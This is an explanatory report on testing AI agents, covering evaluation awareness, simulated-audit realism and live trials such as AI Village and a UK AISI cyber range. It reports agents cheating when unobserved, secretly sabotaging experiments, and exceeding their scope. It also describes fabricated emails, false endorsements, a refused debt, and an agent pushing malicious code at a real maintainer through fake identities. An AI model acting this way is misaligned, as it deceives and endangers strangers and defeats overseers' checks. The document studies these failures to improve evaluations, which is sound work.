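Researchers can study how agents behave when told they are being tested by choosing which runs mention a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative because they come from one environment and a couple of days' work.

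There is less systematic evidence that agents act recklessly when they suspect a test. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, while running a simulated vending business, reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The model also lied and colluded with competitors, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to, so it kept some limits despite believing that nobody would be hurt.

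In other studies, it is unclear whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI lab that was about to run an experiment the model objected to. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. With so few runs, this difference is almost no evidence either way.

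An agent's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it suspects one. *SayDo* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when controlling simulated robots, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, however, it noted that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse a dangerous pour, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Orne used the term "good subject" for human participants who similarly try to do what they think the experimenter wants.

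*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations during ordinary use by customers. The gap was widest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose changed their success rates substantially, and telling them a wrong one changed the rates substantially in the opposite direction.

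This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But a designed test may also be harder than the production case it resembles, which could account for part of the gap between tests and production.

Researchers have also edited suspicion into or out of a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews this work and reports that the edits changed the rate of covert actions in one study and had at most small effects in another. Researchers therefore have no general correction to apply to a test score.

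### How researchers measure and raise realism

One way to keep agents from recognizing simulations is to make the simulations more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates everything the tested model encounters, including users and tool results.

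To measure realism, another copy of the tested model read pairs of complete transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and had to choose the more realistic one in each pair. The audit's "win rate" is how often the copy picked the audit. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. Separately, two judge models scored how clearly the tested model voiced suspicion during the audit.

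The first technique spends extra computation on each thing the auditor does.

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the result of a file search.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. The copy compares the two versions and keeps the more lifelike one.
5. After two rounds of this, the winner meets the winners of three parallel attempts in a knockout, and the tested model sees only the final version.

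In a variant, the copy scores each draft separately. The researchers give it the conversation so far, including the draft, and use the probability it assigns to the answer "deployment" as the score. This worked about as well as the pairwise comparisons. An older filter in Petri also scores single actions, and triggers a revision when the score is too low.

The second technique replaces part of the simulation with real software. Coding agents normally work inside a program such as Claude Code, which supplies their instructions and tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside the real program while the auditor still invented what happened there. They used this technique only for coding scenarios, so the table has two baselines.

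| Tested model | Win rate, all scenarios | With extra computation | Win rate, coding scenarios | With real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The gains from real software were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the techniques worked best in the coding scenarios, where it brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. Extra computation also reduced the suspicion the models voiced, while real software had little effect on it.

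The gains may be somewhat overstated because copies of the same model chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts, so the auditor may have learned to produce transcripts that this model rates highly. The fall in voiced suspicion is better evidence because it concerns the tested model's own reasoning during the audit.

More realistic audits also stuck less closely to their assigned scenarios, with the score for audits of GPT-5.5 falling from 0.88 to 0.73. This is understandable, because leaving out the opportunity for sabotage is an easy way to make a sabotage test look like ordinary office work. The gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at audits that had stayed close to their assignment.

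Three of the models misbehaved more in the realistic audits than in the ordinary ones, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. A change in how much the models suspected a test could explain this, but so could changes in the scenarios. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's misconduct was often drastic, such as emailing a regulator when it couldn't reach anyone at the company. In the realistic audits, it could usually reach someone there.

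Simulated sessions remained less realistic than real ones even for mundane work. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique on its own reached a win rate of 20%. The task was the same in both versions, so something in the simulated surroundings revealed that it was an audit.

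### Whether tests must therefore be live

Agents can recognise a test even when it runs on the live web, so the fact that models notice simulations doesn't by itself show that tests must be live. BrowseComp sends agents to real websites, but its questions still look like test questions. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark in some runs and decrypted its answers.

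Ahlqvist and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Live access helps only with the first kind. An email revealing an affair just before the agent's shutdown would look staged even on a real mail server. To make that task real, researchers would need an executive who was actually having an affair, and no ethics board would approve the experiment.

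The step also fails if researchers can make tests more realistic without involving outsiders. Both of Ahlqvist and colleagues' techniques do this, and building tests from records of real use is another option. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing descriptions of specific tests from training data, but admits that the case for this rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments. If Hsu and Arnesen are right that a test's apparent purpose matters, researchers could also reduce the gap by writing tests whose purpose agents are less likely to misread.

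The argument for live tests is stronger if detection improves faster than simulation, and these results suggest that it does. Audits of Opus 4.8 won 7% of their comparisons with all the extra computation, while audits of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 won 10% with none. In the variant that scores drafts one by one, refined audits of Opus 4.7 won 11%, while unrefined audits won 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for the still weaker Haiku 4.5. In both cases, moving to a more capable model cancelled the whole gain from the technique. The results cover only a few models from one company, but they fit the pattern in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

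A test can still be useful despite a low win rate. The judge sees a real transcript next to the simulated one and knows that one of them is fake, while an agent at work has no such hint. By the formula above, recognition also does no damage unless it changes behaviour. Developers could aim for models that act the same whether or not they suspect a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude. Fable 5.2's sharp drop in cheating suggests that at least one recent model is moving away from that goal.

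Researchers can check for such changes without running a live experiment by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This works only for situations that already occur in ordinary use. There may be no records of rare and dangerous situations, which are also the ones where a live test could do the most harm.

Better simulations may also create a problem, because an agent that has met many convincing imitations has less reason to believe that a real website is real. Some agents have already mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

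## Agents released among the public

AI Village is a live environment that the nonprofit Sage has run every weekday since April 2025. Sage gives each agent a computer, an email account and an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. For most of 2025, the agents could write to anyone without a human reading the message first. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that on the last day of the year, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although it was using the real internet.

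### Sage's reasons for a live test

The Village's software sends each agent's model a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as a click or a typed sentence, and the software carries it out and sends the next screenshot. After about 40 actions, the agent writes notes on what to remember and starts again from them. Agents also talk to one another in a group chat. Staff usually send the agents only one to four steering messages a week, according to *How the AI Village works* by Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator.

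Sage started with four agents working two hours a day. By June 2026 it had more than 15 working four hours a day, which cost about $10,000 a month. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Tekofsky, who works on the project, argues that standard benchmarks can measure whether a model solves a coding problem, but not what happens when someone gives an agent internet access and tells it to build an audience. Sage wanted both to see and to show the public how agents handle ambiguity, what they do when stuck and whether they make things up. A funding application for the project, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, lists "Show, rather than tell" among its principles.

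The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested the idea to Sage, gave the project $100,000 and guessed that the AI safety field should spend about $4 million a year on it. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) compares the Village to a row of pictures made by successive versions of an image generator, which conveys progress better than a table of scores. He also hoped that long runs would reveal things nobody had predicted. For example, agents might knowingly break the rules their developers had trained them to follow, or all start seeking money and status regardless of their assigned goals.

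Kokotajlo considered three ways the project could do harm. It could add to the hype about AI, help AI companies find and fix their models' weaknesses, or make people so fond of the agents that they would trust later ones too much. He did not list harm to the strangers who would receive the agents' emails. He thought the benefits of an informed public outweighed the three harms he listed. Some commenters disagreed, mainly because they saw the Village as a capabilities benchmark that companies could train against.

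### What nine months of agents turned up

In 2025, Sage set 16 goals for 19 models. With viewers helping in the chat, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After Sage closed the chat to humans, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed and attracted 98 subscribers to a blog.

Some of their failures took hours or weeks to develop. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for the event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, which wasted more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, recorded the results in its notes as software bugs, and then treated later misclicks as more bugs. For two weeks it acted as if it were trapped, and it published a plea for help. A ten-minute test would probably have recorded only the invented list and a few misclicks.

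When the agents ran their own experiment on human subjects, they forgot to include a control condition, and Sage had to step in to stop them from misleading participants about payment or ethics board approval. Few researchers would have thought to simulate these problems.

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Most models have had only one long-lived copy, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's despair came from the model or from unlucky early misclicks preserved in its notes. Running ten copies with blank notes would help settle this. Sage later added a second copy of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different software around it. Binksmith reports no major difference in competence between the two copies over four months.

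### Three hundred emails to charities and journalists

In autumn 2025, Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty and later to create a popular daily puzzle. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents set out to promote it. Over two weeks, four of them tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, as Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

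Most of the emails also contained false statements. Heifer International, the only charity to answer, turned the agents down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, although Opus 4.1's own notes still recorded the rejection.

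The puzzle emails also contained falsehoods. Sonnet 4.5 told a games channel that it had been following the channel's videos "for years", and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails during these projects, all of them truthful.

These emails are good evidence that agents can exaggerate to strangers without anyone telling them to. They are poor evidence about how often agents do so, because 300 emails from four agents don't count as 300 separate observations. A standard correction in survey statistics is

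$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of emails, *m* is the number per agent, and *ρ* measures how alike one agent's emails are, from 0 (no more alike than emails by different agents) to 1 (identical). With 75 emails per agent and an invented but plausible *ρ* of 0.3, the 300 emails provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Even that figure is too high, because the formula assumes that the agents didn't influence one another, and they were repeating each other's claims about Heifer.

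The same problem affects a larger count. Sage later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. But the summaries come from fewer than 20 models with long memories. Agents also fabricated things without saying they would, and the search wouldn't count those cases.

### The thank-you note to Rob Pike

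For Christmas, Sage told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found his email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It sent him six paragraphs of praise on 25 December.

Pike wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the Village's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). He found that the creators of two other programming languages had received similar notes the same morning.

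Willison thought the Village was an interesting test of frontier models, but objected to it wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He also thought Sage's account of the 300 emails had missed the point by concentrating on the agents' errors, which were to be expected. He considered it irresponsible to let agents send unsolicited email without human review, because a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and this objection would apply even to an accurate thank-you note.

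Researchers at the University of Zurich drew a similar complaint before agents of this kind existed, when they posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users.

Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't thought much about the question. The agents needed email accounts because Sage wanted to know how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the time lost was probably minimal, but conceded that Sage should have changed the instructions when the agents began emailing charities. Sage had since told them not to send unsolicited emails.

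Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 50 people each spent two minutes on an email, the total was less than two hours. But Willison was objecting to who made the decision, and this doesn't answer him. Lost time also wasn't the only harm. Heifer's name appeared in false endorsements sent to other charities, and some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, for the note to Pike because the sender called itself "Claude Opus 4.5".

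Willison first thought that Sage should have switched off the email accounts, but then realised this wouldn't work because an agent with a browser can sign up for a free account elsewhere. If an agent's computer is unrestricted, part of the safeguard has to be an instruction, which is only as reliable as the agent is at following it.

Sage has since added human review. Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. Agents don't need permission to answer people who write to them first or to contact other AIs.

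Willison (2026) later made a similar request of all such experiments, asking that human operators stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. He was commenting on a Stockholm café run by the agent Mona. He noted that Mona had sent the police a diagram that they returned for revision, and that it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. He considered this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note.

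### How friendly audiences and safeguards change the results

The Village's early successes depended partly on its fans. Viewers helped the agents in the chat, and AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the main source of donations in 2025 was people following the agents' progress. These donors gave real money, but they were much friendlier than the strangers a fundraiser normally has to persuade.

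An exchange under Kokotajlo's pitch concerned the same problem. While planning their event in the park, the agents had approached Lighthaven, a conference venue run by the team behind LessWrong, a forum where the AI safety community is well represented. Someone from Lighthaven explained that the venue had declined largely because an event there would feel "more fake" than one at a mainstream venue, though it also wasn't a good deal for Lighthaven. A manager with no interest in AI might have ignored the email or asked for a deposit, and the agents would have had to deal with that.

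A member of the Village team mostly agreed, but pointed out that looking for sympathetic people is a sensible strategy, and that if agents think of it themselves, this is evidence of how well they understand their situation. This seems right as long as the result comes with a description of who helped, because the claim that an agent can book a venue from people who like AI experiments is narrower than the claim that it can book a venue in general.

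The person from Lighthaven wanted to know whether the agents could successfully email people who didn't know about the test. Pike was one of them. The test is more realistic when the recipient is an unsuspecting outsider than when the recipient is friendly.

Safeguards also change the results. When Sage repeated the charity fundraiser in 2026 with far more capable models, the agents raised only $510. The chat was now closed to humans, fewer people were following, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Kozobarich adds that the rules against cold contact made outreach harder. Much of the agents' promotion went to other AIs, which have no money to donate. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

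These changes all came at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The two fundraisers show at most that better models don't always raise more money when other conditions also change. AI Village makes a similar point, comparing the project to anthropology in a real village and noting that the first AI fundraiser can't be repeated.

A dispute in August 2026 shows how hard it is to find the causes of an agent's behavior, even with complete records. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed about 5,000 units of play money from a stranger on the prediction market Manifold and bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. On 6 August it was still considering selling at a loss to repay the debt. By noon the next day it was refusing to repay, even if someone gave it the full amount.

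*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (2026), by a follower of the project, recounts what happened in between. Somebody hacked the agent's Manifold account and sent away most of its money. Another agent, GLM-5.2, which was assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, then described the requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed its notes to say it should ignore all such pressure.

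The follower concludes that GLM-5.2's warnings helped to cause the refusal. The timing fits, but the hack or the approaching deadline could have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to restart Opus 4.6 from its notes of that morning, with and without GLM-5.2. Nobody would have thought to test this without the live run, but the test would be better done in a simulation, where it wouldn't upset anyone on Manifold.

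Human review of outgoing messages would have done little to prevent the quarrel, since agents may answer people who write to them. The lender lost only play money, but other people on Manifold spent time trying to reason with an agent that had decided to ignore them.

### An app in the App Store

Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of live access from a single, carefully prepared task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying a few runs closely. They call these open-world evaluations and include AI Village and Anthropic's office shop among them.

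They argue that benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability, because any task specific enough to score automatically is also specific enough to train on. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail on a CAPTCHA unrelated to the skill being tested or run out of a small budget. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the CAPTCHA, record having done so, and let the agent continue. The result shows roughly the best an agent can do, which gives institutions some warning before many people can do the same thing cheaply.

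Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The coding was deliberately easy because the evaluation mainly tested whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later, although its sound switch did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent delegated these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

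People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form.

The researchers had told the agent that it was in an evaluation. They argue that evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for alignment tests, and that an agent which publishes an app has shown it can do so, whatever it believes about being tested. This is a good argument about capability, but inventing a phone number is a matter of propensity. The researchers had also told the agent that they would judge it by how much avoidable help it needed, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one. The run can't show whether an ordinary user's agent would do the same.

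Their safeguards were better than the Village's in 2025. Two practice runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The agent worked on an isolated virtual machine, researchers checked on it daily, and a human had to approve the public release. The researchers also gave Apple the results four weeks before publishing them. Apple's reviewers were still outsiders, because they handled the app without knowing about the experiment. But reviewing apps from registered developers is their job, and one more app is a small burden, whereas Pike had not agreed to receive thank-you notes.

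The daily checks still missed the phone number, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second AI system monitor the agent's actions as they happen. They cite the Village's emails as another case where this would have helped.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only one time in twenty would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the run gives reasonable grounds for ruling out only success rates below 5%. That may be enough for a warning about spam. At a 5% success rate and $25 an attempt, a spammer would need 20 attempts on average for each published app and would spend $500, plus the cost of getting past Apple's account checks. Someone who wants an agent to publish their company's only app needs a much better estimate.

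### Real money and pretend money

Financial markets are easier to imitate than Apple's reviewers because their prices are public. In paper trading, an agent sees live prices and places pretend orders, and a program calculates what those orders would have earned. The program can send the same confirmations as a real exchange, so they don't have to reveal that the money is pretend.

The company Nof1 used real money in its contest Alpha Arena. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX won with $12,231 and DeepSeek finished with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss, by OpenAI's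 model, at 63%.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* justifies Nof1's contest by arguing that models absorb fixed benchmarks during training, so a high score may reflect memory. Nof1 therefore wants to test decisions in real, competitive environments. This is a good reason to use live prices, since no model can have memorised future prices. But paper trading, which is done with simulated money, can use live prices too, so the argument doesn't show that the contest needs real money.

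A fortnight is also too short to separate skill from luck. If an account's value typically moves by 5% a day and the daily moves are independent, it will typically move by about 5% × √16 = 20% over 16 trading days. Among six independent traders with no skill and no fees, the best would on average finish about 25% up, slightly ahead of Qwen's 22%. Paper trading can't lengthen the fortnight, but researchers could use it to run 100 copies of each model through the same period at little cost, and at least see how much of the result depends on chance in the models' own decisions.

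Paper trading fails when an agent's orders are large enough to move the price. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first, then has to pay more for the rest, while a simulation may fill the whole order at the price on the screen. Traders often estimate the effect with a rule of thumb:

$$\text{price change} \approx \sigma \sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here *σ* is how much the price typically moves in a day, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the total value traded that day. In a market where the price typically moves 3% and people trade $10 billion in a day, a $10,000 order moves the price by about 0.003%. That is 30 cents on the whole order, which is probably less than the exchange's fee. At this size, a paper account and a real one should give nearly the same result.

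For a little-traded coin that moves 10% a day on $10 million of trade, a $1 million order moves the price by about 3.2%. If the agent expected to gain *g* on the trade, the price movement equals the whole expected gain when

$$Q = V\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

With an expected gain of 1%, this happens at an order of $100,000. The paper account would show a profit on the $1 million order, while the real one would probably lose money.

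Small orders can add up to the same problem if many people use the same agent. If 10,000 copies in the larger market each buy $10,000 worth on the same day, they move the price by about 0.3%, or 100 times as much as one copy. A trial of a single copy would not reveal this effect, whether it used simulated or real money.

Other traders may also react to what they know about an agent. The follower who wrote about the Manifold loan believes that people there were reading Opus 4.6's published thoughts and trading on whether it would repay. Paper trading can't reproduce this, because its orders never reach other traders.

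The first season of Alpha Arena posed little risk to outsiders. Nof1 supplied the money, and people who trade on an exchange expect to deal with strangers whose methods they don't know. But at $10,000 per model, the season probably revealed little that paper trading at live prices would have missed. Real orders become more informative when they are large enough to move prices, but then the agent's mistakes also start to cost other people money.

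## Security tests given real internet access on purpose

A trading agent's mistakes mostly lose its owner's money, but an agent in a security test can hurt a stranger. It is told to break into computers, and it may be wrong about which ones it is allowed to attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave such agents open internet access to make a test more realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of them targeted real people.

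### The range and the open connection

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for security exercises. The agent searches the network for a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. In this exercise, it had to break into three connected networks to reach the final flag. To compare a new range with an existing one, the institute ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs.

The institute made two unusual choices to measure the most the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, because otherwise a low score might only mean that a filter had stopped the agent. The models still had their usual training in how to behave. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises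 UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, they were not "helpful-only variants", which lack this training.

The agents could solve the task without touching anyone else's systems. A commenter on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), citing the technical report, says the flags were only inside the range. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, writes that the task did not require the model's out-of-scope actions. The agents needed a source of software, but a server with copies of approved packages could probably have supplied most of it. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

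In a number of runs, the institute had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent believed there was no solution within the permitted scope. According to the same commenter, agents on the harder range were sometimes given the other range's instructions, and the prompt also told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the right instructions.

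The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not specify what they could do on the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy that the agents went well beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". The technical report describes social engineering, or manipulating people to get access, as a recognised part of an attacker's work. If researchers copy a human attacker's working conditions closely enough, the agents will also be able to contact and deceive strangers.

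### What the agents did to strangers

In the worst run, which lasted more than a day, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found an open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

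Someone then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, and used one of its other identities to say that it had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), it planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that the second would look independent.

A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainers, the suspicious user and GitHub's staff were all outsiders who lost at least some time. The programmers who received thank-you notes from AI Village also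 lost time, but trusting the sender would not have harmed them.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. In the same run, it put attack code meant for the range on a server that anyone on the internet could reach, but the set-up didn't work.

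On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so some had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

### How often it happened

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across 9 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

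| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The intervals come from a standard formula for proportions, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96:

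$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these weren't. An agent that finds a working account and a set of instructions on GitHub is more likely to go out of bounds than one that starts from nothing. If this reuse made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between 4% and 18%. The reuse probably also raised the rate itself, and widening the interval doesn't correct for that.

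The misconfigured prompts probably also raised the rate. UK AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. A range with correct prompts and no leftovers from earlier runs might therefore have produced a rate well below 8%.

The overall rate also depends on how often the institute ran each model. With the same rates for each model, the overall rate would have been 3.4% if the institute had run all seven equally often, and about 21% if it had run only Mythos 5. The rates for each model are more useful. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same true rate, a difference as large as the one observed would occur only about 2% of the time, again assuming independent runs.

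The 19 actions are even less suitable for statistics than the 10 runs. The institute says they cluster into a few connected behaviours and that most belong to one sustained effort by one agent. But they show that a model can deceive a stranger for hours without anyone telling it to.

### What a sealed range would have missed

A sealed range would have had no maintainer for the agents to deceive. The designers could have simulated one, but they didn't expect agents to go looking for people. UK AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, and this is the strongest point in favour of the live connection.

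Once the institute knew what to look for, though, it could reproduce the behaviour without the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports a follow-up with 100 simulated security challenges. In each, the agent had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and could also reach simulated outsiders such as software maintainers. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models.

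The 60% from the simulation and the 21% from the live test aren't directly comparable. The simulated scenarios all began with a record of failure, which makes a drastic step more likely, and the live figure counts every kind of unsanctioned action. The two tests did give similar ratios between models, with Mythos 5's rate about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's in the live test and about nine times in the simulation. The live ratio depends on a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the similarity may be luck, but both tests put the two models in the same order.

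Some parts of the incident are still hard to simulate. The suspicious user and the unhelpful maintainer were real people making their own decisions, and the agent had to improvise when they challenged it. Agents could help one another across runs because their posts stayed on GitHub. A range that resets after every run would have deleted those posts, although designers could easily add a shared noticeboard now that they know agents would use one.

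The institute opened the connection so that the agents could fetch tools while it measured their hacking skill. Its findings about deception were unplanned and came from a part of the environment that the measurement didn't need.

### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

The test involved real people, but it didn't show whether the agent knew they were real. According to the technical report, the models at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with "real GitHub". Yet Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and stated in its reasoning that they were simulated.

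Järviniemi and colleagues tested how firmly Mythos 5 held this belief. Like the Village's agents, the model worked from summaries of its own earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of the model's actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

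With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack, even with all 16 clarifications, where it did so in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. When asked directly, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment. In 17% it argued that a genuine contest would never authorise an attack on a third party, so the maintainer had to be part of the contest. That argument is circular because it assumes the contest's designers intended the attack.

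Orne and Evans' subjects threw acid because they similarly assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Their assumption was correct, but Mythos 5's was not, because the institute was relying partly on the model's own training to keep it from hurting anyone.

Every bad reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They also found more bad reasons in Mythos 5's answers than in those of less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task shapes what the model concludes. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete their tasks, but say the evidence for this is indirect.

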